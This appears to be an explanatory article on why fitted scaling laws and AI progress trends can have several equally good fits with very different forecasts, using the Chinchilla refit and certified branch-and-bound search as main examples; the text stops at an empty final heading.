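# Non-uniqueness and uncertainty in fitted models of AI capability trends

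## How a fitted trend can have more than one answer

Curve fitting means choosing a formula and adjusting its constants until it matches a set of measurements. Analysts often forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by fitting a curve to past results and extending it to a later date or a larger scale. A fit is non-unique when several sets of constants, or several formulas, match the measurements about equally well. This matters mainly when those fits give different forecasts, as they often do. An analyst who then reports only one of them makes the forecast look more certain than the data justify.

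Researchers have found this problem in several well-known pieces of work on AI. It affects scaling laws, which predict an AI model's error from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it (its compute). It also affects the time horizons of METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, and the Capabilities Index of the research institute Epoch AI. Estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces have the same problem, and so does the AI Futures timelines model. The statistical work on the problem is older than all of these and comes largely from physics and biology.

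### The parts of a fit

Every fit starts from data. For a scaling law these are pairs of numbers: the compute x that went into training an AI model, and the loss L, an error score, that the finished model reached on a test set. A set of such training runs of increasing size is a scaling ladder. The analyst then picks a formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, work mainly with the most popular one for scaling laws, which for a single input reads

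L = E + A·x^(−α)

Its parameters are the constants E, A and α. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became. A is the size of the reducible part of the loss at x = 1, and the exponent α determines how fast that part shrinks as x grows.

To compare one choice of parameters with another, the analyst needs a score. A fitting loss measures the mismatch between formula and data, for instance as the sum of the squared gaps between them. (The name is unfortunate here, since the data of a scaling law are themselves losses.) An alternative score is the likelihood, the probability that the formula with given parameters assigns to the data observed, read as a function of the parameters. Suppose the observations scatter independently around the curve, with bell-shaped noise of constant variance σ². For that case Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, give the logarithm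 of the likelihood as

ℓ(θ) = −(1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))² − (N/2) log(2πσ²)

where f is the formula, θ stands for its parameters and N is the number of data points. Only the sum of squares depends on θ, so the parameters with the highest likelihood are also those with the smallest squared gaps.

An optimiser is a program that searches for the parameter values with the best score. A typical one starts from a guess, moves towards better values and stops when small steps no longer help. It has then found a local optimum, a point better than all its neighbours. This may not be the global optimum, the best point anywhere in the allowed range. The parameter values at the best point it finds are the fit. To extrapolate, the analyst then puts a larger x, or a later date, into the formula and calculates the result.

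Finding the best-scoring parameter values does not show how many others would have scored almost as well. The values that score within a stated tolerance of the best make up the near-optimal set, also known as the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the second name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes the Rashomon effect as the existence of many different but equally good models, which leaves a modeller unable to determine which of them generated the data. The range of forecasts across the near-optimal set is called the prediction envelope.

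### An invented example

The two curves below are made up for illustration and describe no real AI system.

Curve A: L = 2.0 + 2.0·x^(−0.30)

Curve B: L = 1.8 + 2.2·x^(−0.248)

Suppose a laboratory has training runs from x = 1 to x = 100, where x is compute as a multiple of its smallest run. The last two rows of the table are beyond this range.

| x | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
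| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| 3 | 3.438 | 3.475 |
| 10 | 3.002 | 3.043 |
| 30 | 2.721 | 2.746 |
| 100 | 2.502 | 2.502 |
| 1,000 | 2.252 | 2.197 |
| 10,000 | 2.126 | 2.024 |

At x = 1 every power of x equals 1, so both curves give 4.0. At x = 100 the power term is 2.0 × 0.251 = 0.502 on curve A and 2.2 × 0.319 = 0.702 on curve B, and adding the floors brings both to 2.502. Between these points the curves differ by at most about 1.4%, near x = 8. If the laboratory had only a handful of runs, with results that scatter by a percent or two, it would struggle to choose between the curves.

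The two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of seven for the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.10. On curve A, the power term must fall to 0.10, so x^0.30 = 2.0/0.10 = 20 and x = 20^(1/0.30), or about 21,700. On curve B, the power term need only fall to 0.30, so x^0.248 = 2.2/0.30 = 7.33 and x = 7.33^(1/0.248), or about 3,100. Curve B reaches a loss of 1.95 at about x = 50,000, but curve A never does because its floor is 2.0.

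The curves match over the data because the lower floor offsets the smaller exponent. On curve A, the reducible part of the loss falls fourfold, from 2.0 to 0.5. Curve B has a lower floor, so more of the same loss is reducible. Its reducible part falls from 2.2 to 0.7, a little more than threefold, which requires a smaller exponent. Intermediate floors also work. A curve with a floor of 1.9, A = 2.1 and an exponent of 0.272 passes through almost the same end points and reaches a loss of 2.10 near x = 5,700.

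Beyond the range of the data, the offset no longer holds. As x grows, both power terms shrink towards zero and the curves approach their floors, which are 0.2 apart. Because the curves are also nearly flat there, a small difference between them produces a large difference in estimates of how much compute is needed to reach a given value, or by what date. Curve B reaches 2.10 at x = 3,100, where curve A is at about 2.18, less than 4% higher. Curve A reaches 2.10 only with seven times as much compute.

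*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) explains that data often determine a few combinations of parameters precisely but leave the individual values uncertain. Predictions are still reliable if they interpolate among the observations or depend on those same combinations. In the invented example, a prediction of the loss at x = 30 meets that condition. A prediction at x = 1,000,000 does not, because it depends mostly on the floor, which the runs up to x = 100 constrain only jointly with the exponent.

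### Four kinds of non-uniqueness

Sometimes different parameter values give exactly the same predictions for all the data. In the formula y = a·b·x, the pairs a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 produce the same line because only the product ab affects y. The parameters a and b are then non-identifiable. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021), which is about models of living cells, defines a parameter as identifiable if two parameter sets can give the same output only when they agree on that parameter. *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) compares exact non-identifiability to gauge invariance in physics, where several mathematical descriptions correspond to one physical state. Even unlimited, noise-free data of the same kind cannot separate a from b. The analyst can set one parameter by convention, rewrite the formula in terms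 of the product, or find a new kind of measurement that depends on a or b alone. The first two remedies usually give up information about scale, but this doesn't matter for a forecast that needs only the product.

A ridge is a milder version of this. The formula in principle allows only one answer, but a change in one parameter offsets a change in another so well that a connected line or region of values fits almost equally well. (On a map of fitting loss, where lower is better, the same shape is a valley.) Curves A and B lie on such a ridge. Transtrum and colleagues use a sum of decaying exponentials as their standard case, in which lowering one decay rate and raising the others to compensate hardly changes the total. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the near-optimal set for an artificial scaling law and found a long, curved region.

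More data of the same kind shortens a ridge, and with enough of it the range of acceptable values becomes finite. Wieland and colleagues use this to distinguish a ridge from the exact case. It also matters a great deal where the new data is collected. Another hundred runs between x = 1 and x = 100 would separate curves A and B slowly, while a single run at x = 10,000, where the curves differ by about 5%, could separate them at once. Wieland and colleagues recommend measuring where the predictions of the fits that remain acceptable differ most.

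Good fits can also lie far apart, with worse ones between them. The likelihood is then multimodal, meaning it has more than one peak. For example, a trend may speed up twice when the analyst's formula allows only one breakpoint, a date at which the slope changes. Placing the breakpoint at either bend may fit well, while placing it halfway between them may fit badly. New data can raise one peak above the other, but if the optimiser has already converged on the lower peak, the analyst has to restart the search from many places to look for the higher one. Some peaks remain equal however much data is added. Swapping the two terms in a sum of two exponentials, for instance, gives the same curve and therefore the same forecast, so it doesn't matter which of these peaks the optimiser finds.

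The remaining kind concerns the formula itself. An exponential and an S-shaped curve look almost alike until the S-curve starts to flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same METR results that METR had described with an exponential, and they concede that data alone cannot rule out either. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the length of task that AI models complete without writing out their reasoning, compares three shapes by R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. The exponential scored 0.87, a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, scored 0.82, and a straight line scored 0.46. These results are strong evidence against the straight line, but they leave two curves with very different forecasts. More measurements from the same years would make the parameters of each curve more precise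 but would not necessarily show which curve is right. Measurements from later years would help more, but part of the forecast period would have passed by then.

### Noise and unfinished searches

Sampling noise is a separate source of error that can look like non-uniqueness. It arises because chance could have produced a different set of observations, and it exists even if every possible dataset has a single, obvious best fit. For example, a straight line fitted to twenty scattered points has a unique slope, but that slope is still an uncertain estimate. The uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent points.

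Analysts usually measure the uncertainty in a fit with the bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*. They draw many new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and refit the formula to each. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty.

In a Bayesian analysis, the prior is a probability distribution over the parameters that describes what the analyst thinks is likely before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes what the analyst thinks is likely afterwards. The likelihood barely changes along a ridge, so the posterior there mostly follows the prior.

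Cross-validation holds back part of the data, fits the formula to the rest and scores the fitted formula's predictions on the held-back part, usually several times with different parts. Efron and Gong (1983) introduced it and the bootstrap to a wider readership. Points held back at random from the middle of a range test only interpolation, and curves A and B would both do well on them.

None of these tools detects rival fits automatically. Reuter and de Franca point out that standard error bars describe only the area around the optimum the search reached, so they don't show whether another peak deserves more trust. A bootstrap has the same limitation if every refit starts from the same guess and settles on the same peak. Variation between refits is informative when it does appear. In *Think Fast*, the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity varied so much between resampled datasets that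 the exponential became the preferred curve, partly for its stability. That stability is a good reason to use the exponential for a headline number, but it is only weak evidence that growth is exponential.

A separate problem is that an optimiser can stop too early, because it reaches its step limit or its progress becomes too slow, and return a point that is not an optimum. More computation would find a better fit to the same data. Early stopping made the error bars of the Chinchilla scaling law implausibly narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei stress that early stopping is hard to distinguish from real ambiguity. Without a proven lower bound on the fitting loss, an analyst who sees a wide spread of fits cannot tell how much of it comes from poor optimisation and how much from the data.

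### Why AI trends are prone to the problem

The data series are short. Scaling ladders often hold a few dozen runs, and Ge and colleagues had 15 frontier models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a trend to 10 GPT models released between February 2019 and November 2025, then projects it to the end of 2030. Five of the ten are GPT-4 or variants of it. The usual likelihood treats observations as independent, but models from one family share designs, data and training methods. Ten of them therefore carry less information than ten independent observations would, and the error bars are too narrow.

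Problems with benchmarks distort the data before any trend is fitted. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty and AI models soon reach the top of it, so a long trend has to combine several benchmarks, which requires further assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that test questions leak into training data and that some benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to measure.

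*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates three years ahead to a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval spans more than a factor of ten, and it assumes that capability scores keep rising linearly.

A growth curve can fit past data well and still leave very different futures possible. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a simple model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched past cases well, but at one end of its 95% range the curve flattened, and at the other cases kept growing exponentially. It gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the 26% was wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a test on complete, noise-free data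 generated by the model itself. Data from the growth phase alone still allowed a wide range of futures, and adding data points did not always narrow it.

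## The Chinchilla scaling law: an optimiser that stopped too early

In 2022 DeepMind published what became the best-known scaling law for language models. The published constants fitted DeepMind's own data poorly. Most of the misfit came from rounding, and the rest came from the optimiser stopping before it reached the best fit. The early stop also made the law's error bars far too narrow. In 2024, outside researchers found the misfit and refitted the law.

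Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. (A language model's parameters are the adjustable weights inside it. They are separate from the constants of the scaling law.) The law has two inputs, the number of model parameters N and the number of training tokens D, a token being a word or a piece of one:

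L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss that a model of limited size would have even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so at a fixed budget a larger model must see fewer tokens. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by α% of itself, and the matching cut in D raises the data term by β% of itself. At the best split these changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives

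N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If a is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget.

### The original fit

To estimate the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithm of each run's final loss with the logarithm of the formula's prediction. They scored each gap z with the Huber loss, which is z²/2 up to a threshold δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond it. Large gaps therefore count in proportion to their size rather than its square, which keeps a few outliers from dominating the fit. They set δ to 0.001, equivalent to a prediction error of about 0.1%, because higher values gave poor predictions for larger runs held out of the fit.

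Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which chooses each step from the slope of the fitting loss and an estimate of its curvature. Since such a search can end in a local optimum, they started it from a grid of points: five values each for α, β and log E, and six each for log A and log B, or 4,500 combinations. They kept the best result and checked that its starting point was not on the edge of the grid. The published law was

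L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Two other methods in the same paper did not use this formula. One found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The other trained models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets and found the best size for each. They estimated the exponent a at 0.50 and 0.49, against 0.46 for the parametric fit. This small difference in the exponent produces a gap in predictions that grows with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the first two methods gave 21 and 27 trillion as the optimal number of training tokens, and the parametric fit gave 94 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the parametric fit's smaller optimal models to a slight curvature in the data, together with the low weight that the Huber loss gave to small runs. This explanation was plausible and gave no reason to suspect the optimiser.

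### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula. They did not have the data, so they recovered part of it from a figure in the original paper. The figure was a vector graphic, which stores the exact position and colour of every point. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 runs and fitted the formula to 240 of them.

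The table compares their result with the published constants, both as printed and in the more precise form in the paper's source file. Standard errors are in brackets. The last row gives N_opt, calculated from each set of constants, at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

| | Published, rounded | Published, more precise | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
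| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Log-likelihood | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 93 | 58 | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues computed the log-likelihoods by turning the Huber loss into a probability distribution with an adjustable width; a higher log-likelihood means a better fit. Even without rounding, the published constants have a log-likelihood 42 lower than the refitted ones. Refitting five constants would normally raise the log-likelihood by about 2.5 by chance, so the gap is very unlikely to be noise.

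The published law has a lower floor and a smaller data exponent than the refit, and the invented curves A and B above differ in the same way. So the original search probably stopped partway along a ridge. But the fits along this stretch were not equally good, so an optimiser that kept going could find a better one.

Besiroglu and colleagues summarise the published fit as implying an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, though the exact number depends on the compute budget and on rounding. To test its results, DeepMind instead trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20. At the same budget, the optimum under the refit is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

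The published error bars were also too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data 100 times and reported an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The refit has a standard error of 0.018 for a, so its 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, fifty times the published width. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would need 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the refit's 240. That is 600,000 runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

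### How the search went wrong

In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain any of this. They wondered whether DeepMind had plotted its data wrongly, or had fitted its scaling law to the many intermediate losses recorded during each run. The Chinchilla team then traced the problem to its optimiser, and the revised version of the paper includes this explanation.

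The team's code averaged the Huber losses of the runs when it should have summed them. Averaging divides the total loss by the number of runs, which doesn't change which constants fit best but does affect when the search ends. An optimiser commonly stops when its latest step has lowered the loss by less than a set tolerance. In SciPy, a widely used library, the default tolerance for losses this small is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

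Suppose the formula misses each of 400 runs by 1%. Each run then contributes 0.001 × (0.01 − 0.0005), or about 0.00001, to the fitting loss, so the sum is about 0.004 and the average about 0.00001. A search that minimises the sum continues as long as each step reduces the loss by at least 0.00005%, but one that minimises the average stops once a step reduces it by less than 0.02%. Along a ridge the loss changes so slowly that the improvement per step can easily fall below 0.02% while the search is still far from the optimum.

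The 4,500 starting points did not help. Multiple starting points protect against converging on the wrong local optimum, but every search had the same stopping rule, so the team was choosing the best of 4,500 unfinished runs. A tighter tolerance, or summing the losses instead of averaging them, would have fixed the problem with almost no extra work.

The same fault then spoiled the bootstrap, which works only if each refit reaches the best fit for its own resample. Suppose, for simplicity, that every refit starts from the same point and covers only a fraction f of the distance to its own optimum. The end points then spread over only f times the true range, so if f is 1/50, the interval is fifty times too narrow. Each resample also held only 80% of the data, which is slightly unusual. If the draws were made without replacement, that would roughly halve the spread, which is far too little to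 explain the result.

An optimiser that stops too early is more dangerous than a noisy one because the failure is harder to notice. An analyst would suspect a problem if the constants varied widely between resamples, but here they barely changed, so the fit looked extremely precise.

Other scaling-law fits are vulnerable to the same problem. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey, refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with different optimisers, starting points and fitting losses. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that, in tests of this kind, optimisers can reach notably different solutions even from similar starting points. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a certified search that can prove how good a fit is. On four ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, they found that a default optimiser run from a standard grid ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest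 possible fitting loss.

### The damage done by rounding

Most of the gap between the printed law and the data came from rounding the published constants. Restoring the missing digits raises the log-likelihood from 562 to 838, and running the optimiser to convergence raises it only a little further, to 880.

The error comes mainly from rounding β, which the paper printed as 0.28 when the fitted value was about 0.285. This small difference matters because β is the exponent on D, the number of training tokens, which is very large. For a run with 100 billion tokens, D^0.005 is about 1.13, so the rounding inflates the data term by 13%, from 0.30 to 0.34. The predicted loss is then too high by 0.04, or roughly 2%. That 2% gap is twenty times the threshold above which the Huber loss grows linearly instead of quadratically. Rounding α or E shifts the prediction by less than 0.005.

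Rounding also changes the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At Gopher's budget, it is 58 with the more precise constants and 93 with the rounded ones. Anyone who used the published constants therefore had a worse version of the law than the one DeepMind had fitted. Two significant figures are too few for an exponent applied to billions or trillions, and for the constants fitted together with it.

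### How far to trust the repair

The refit depends on data read off a picture. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to estimate its scale from the position of the labels. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, extracted the points again from the original file and got model sizes that differed by about 10%. With the corrected sizes, A fell from 482 to 370 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, both changes of about one standard error, while β stayed at 0.37. These small changes are reassuring. One of the replication's authors has also reported that making the original mistake on the reconstructed points reproduces the published law, which is a stronger check because it would be hard to explain if the points were badly wrong.

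The five excluded runs are a bigger concern. They had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. Nobody has explained why. Including them raises β to 0.45 and B to 12,530, though B's standard error is 61,650. The published constants still fit badly. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the best ratio becomes 25.6 tokens per parameter, but this is hard to reconcile with the constants in the same table, which imply about 6 at Gopher's budget. The table also gives a as 0.512, although its exponents imply 0.57. Excluding the five runs is defensible, since no practical model is trained on so little text, but the refit's support for a ratio of 20 depends partly on that choice.

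Even without the outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the repaired fit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far beyond the data. The best model at that scale could therefore range from 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens.

Choosing the wrong split wastes less compute than this suggests, because the loss changes fairly little near the best split. If the refit's central values are right, the best ratio at that scale is about 16 tokens per parameter. A laboratory that trained at 4 would waste about 16% of its compute, and one that trained at 40 would waste about 7%. For a run of that size, either is still a lot of money, so Besiroglu and colleagues have a point when they say that better estimates would pay for themselves.

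### Which conclusions depended on the fit

Forecasts of the loss itself were the most affected. At 20 tokens per parameter and 10²¹ FLOP, which is inside the range of the data, the more precise published constants predict a loss of 2.30 and the refit predicts 2.31. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they predict 1.80 and 1.88. The published law's forecast of 1.80 is below 1.82, the lowest loss the refit allows at any scale.

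The two laws also differ on what limits a model's performance. Under the published constants, 0.09 of Chinchilla's loss comes from limited size and 0.14 from limited data. Under the refit, about 0.08 comes from each. The published constants therefore make the argument that language models are mainly short of text look stronger than it should. Besiroglu and colleagues name a popular blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that used those constants to illustrate how developers might run out of data. They also list work on the trade-off between training and running costs, a study of carbon footprints, and several of Epoch AI's own analyses, including an upper bound on the compute needed for AI that could replace human researchers. They say that many of these results may need revision. Each result may still be right, but it has to be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

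The practical advice to train smaller models on more text was much better supported. Two of DeepMind's three methods did not use the faulty fit, and both supported increasing model size and data at about the same rate. Independent training runs also support the advice. Kaplan and colleagues had published an earlier law in 2020 that estimated *a* as 0.73. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced that law, corrected three features of its method and then found excellent agreement with Chinchilla.

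The direct test is less informative about the ratio of tokens to parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same compute. Gopher had seen about one token per parameter, so the result shows that 20 tokens per parameter is better than one, but not that 20 is better than 60. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated that the best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, with the lower figure coming from the faulty fit, and they trained a model only at the upper end.

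Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, defend the rule against a different kind of error. They found that the model sizes in DeepMind's table differ from those given by a standard formula for the listed architectures, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They refitted the law with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

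They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by a constant changed the level of the best ratio but not its trend, because A changed to compensate and the exponents hardly changed. Adding a constant to every size distorted the fit more, since it changes small sizes proportionally more than large ones. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the best ratio no longer stayed flat as compute grew. Errors that shrank large models and inflated small ones, or the reverse, had a similar effect on the trend. Random noise mainly widened the intervals.

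Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. This is fair for the ratio of 20, at least near the scales where DeepMind trained its models. But they used the replication's fitting code, so their tests apply to the repaired fit, and they kept the same formula throughout. The other constants are also less robust than the ratio. When they added a constant to the sizes, the floor E varied from 1.57 to 1.90, more than twice the gap between its values in the published law and the refit.

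The rule also leaves out the cost of running the model, which many developers now have to consider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the ratio of 20, but stresses that it is optimal only for the lowest training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text. To decide how much more, the developer needs to know the loss at ratios far from 20. DeepMind's first two methods cannot be used to estimate that loss, so the developer has to use the parametric fit.

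## Scaling laws refitted: equally good fits with different forecasts

Other constants clearly fit better than the published Chinchilla ones, but finding the best fit does not always settle the forecast, because constants that fit almost as well may predict something different. Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how far apart such predictions can be. They also wrote an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best one and, for simple formulas, can bound the forecasts of all fits that are nearly as good.

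Let L_fit(θ) be the fitting loss at parameter values θ, and let Θ be the range of values that the analyst is prepared to consider. In symbols, the near-optimal set for a tolerance ε is

S_ε = {θ in Θ : L_fit(θ) ≤ L_min + ε}

where L_min is the lowest fitting loss anywhere in Θ. The prediction envelope at a scale x* is the range of L(x*; θ) over S_ε.

Mlodozeniec and Frei used the same log-scale Huber loss as the Chinchilla team. When the gaps between a curve and the runs are well above 0.1%, this loss is almost proportional to the average percentage gap. If the best curve is off by 1.00% on average, a tolerance of 1% of L_min admits curves that are off by up to about 1.01%. Few analysts would reject a curve over a difference that small.

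### A ladder built to be ambiguous

The first test used artificial data from a known curve made of two power laws joined end to end. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.474 up to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 0.331 beyond that. Mlodozeniec and Frei took ten points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, added 2% random noise, and fitted the usual formula E + A·C^(−α), where C is compute. They ran the fit twice, starting once near the constants of the steep piece and once near those of the shallow piece.

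The two searches ended at different fits whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12%. The better fit was within 0.02% of the minimum fitting loss. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the compute of the largest training run, the two fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Among all fits within 1% of the minimum fitting loss, forecasts of the loss at that scale ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

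Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the example to have several good fits, so it shows that the effect can be large but not that it is common. The formula is also wrong for these data, because the true curve has a bend and no floor. The best fitting loss, 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, implies an average gap of about 6% between the fit and the data, three times the noise level, so an analyst who knew the noise level would have seen a problem before forecasting.

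The true curve also lies outside the envelope. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, its loss is about 0.045, far below the lowest forecast of 0.120. Every near-optimal fit reproduced the bend with a loss floor, but the true loss kept falling. The proof covers only the good fits of one formula, so the true loss can fall outside the envelope if that formula is wrong.

### Four real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei then took four scaling ladders from the literature. One comes from models that Apple researchers trained on DCLM, a public collection of training text, and another from Delphi, an open set of training runs by the Marin Project. The other two are for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, with losses taken from published figures.

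| Ladder | Training runs | Compute range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 149 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ to 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ to 1.0 × 10²² |

They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla law to each ladder in the standard way, with L-BFGS and a grid of 3,125 starting points. Then, among other constants that fitted at least as well, they searched for those that gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Across the ladders, the two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

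These factors reflect more than ambiguity in the data, because the standard fits ended 2% to 180% above the minimum fitting loss. Suppose the best curve misses the runs by 0.5% on average. A fit 2% above the minimum then misses them by about 0.51%, so it is a plausible alternative. A fit 180% above the minimum misses them by about 1.3%, and a better optimiser would have replaced it.

Some of this excess was probably easy to avoid. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe a standard procedure that averages the Huber losses and leaves the SciPy library's stopping rule at its default. The same combination stopped the Chinchilla team's search too early in 2022. Because this is common practice, the bands do show the uncertainty many laboratories would face, but a laboratory that tightened the stopping rule would probably get narrower ones.

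Extra starting points were a less reliable remedy. Going from 3,125 to 32,768 generally narrowed the bands, but on Llama 3 a grid of only 32 points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. The finer grid doesn't include all of the coarse grid's points, so the coarse grid can by chance contain a better starting point.

The search for the extreme curves was a local search from 20 starting points and may have missed more extreme ones, which would make the bands too narrow. Poor standard fits make the bands too wide. Because the errors run in both directions, the factors of 14 and 146 are neither upper nor lower limits on the ambiguity in the data.

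The standard forecast can be right even when the band of forecasts is wide. To check its forecasts for Delphi, the Marin Project trained seven larger models, up to 10²³ FLOP, and reports that its scaling laws held about 300 times past the fit. But the fitting loss alone gives no reason to choose the standard forecast over others in the band.

### How branch and bound works

A grid of starting points provides no information about the space between the points. Branch and bound, a standard technique for finding global optima, covers that space by ruling out whole regions at once, which requires a quick way to show that every curve in a region fits badly.

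Mlodozeniec and Frei obtain one by changing coordinates. For a single input, they rewrite E + A·x^(−α) as

L = E + K·r^s, with s = log(x/x_min), K = A·x_min^(−α) and r = e^(−α)

where x_min is the smallest x in the data. K is the reducible loss at the smallest run, and r is the factor by which it shrinks each time x grows 2.72-fold. Since s is never negative for the runs in the ladder, raising E, K or r can never lower the prediction for any of them. The prediction is then said to be monotone in all three.

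A box is a range for each of the three parameters. The corner with all the lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest, so calculating these two predictions bounds those of every curve in the box. If an observed loss lies outside the range for its run, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the fitting loss of any curve in the box.

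To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose three runs at x = 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 4.00, 3.00 and 2.50. To keep the numbers round, let r be the shrinkage per tenfold increase in x. In the box, E and K each range from 1.9 to 2.1, and r ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The algorithm cuts the box in two at r = 0.6 because r has the widest range.

| x | Observed loss | Predictions, whole box | Half with r from 0.4 to 0.6 | Half with r from 0.6 to 0.8 |
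|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 to 4.20 | 3.80 to 4.20 | 3.80 to 4.20 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.66 to 3.78 | 2.66 to 3.36 | 3.04 to 3.78 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.20 to 3.44 | 2.20 to 2.86 | 2.58 to 3.44 |

The search cannot rule out the whole box, because all three observations lie within its ranges. In the half with the higher r, the lowest possible prediction at x = 100 is 1.9 + 1.9 × 0.6² = 2.58, which is 3.4% too high. At x = 10, the smallest possible miss is 1.3%. Any curve in this half therefore misses by an average of at least (0 + 1.3 + 3.4)/3, or about 1.6%. If the search has already found a curve that misses by 1% on average, it can discard this half without trying any of its curves. The other half stays in the search because all three observations still lie within its ranges.

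The lower bound may be below the loss of every fit in the box, because the curve that comes closest to one run may be far from another, but it tightens as the boxes shrink. At each step, the algorithm splits the box with the smallest lower bound and records the best fit found so far. The true minimum must lie between the smallest remaining bound and the loss of that best fit. The search stops when these two values are within ε of each other. The remaining gap is the certificate, which proves that no fit in the declared range can have a loss more than ε below that of the best fit found.

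To find the upper edge of a prediction envelope, the algorithm searches the boxes in a different order, starting with the one that allows the highest forecast at the target scale. It discards any box that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when the remaining box with the highest possible forecast contains only fits within a slightly relaxed tolerance, and the top corner of that box gives the upper edge. A mirror-image search gives the lower edge. On the artificial ladder, finding each edge took at most 45 seconds.

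### The limits of the proof

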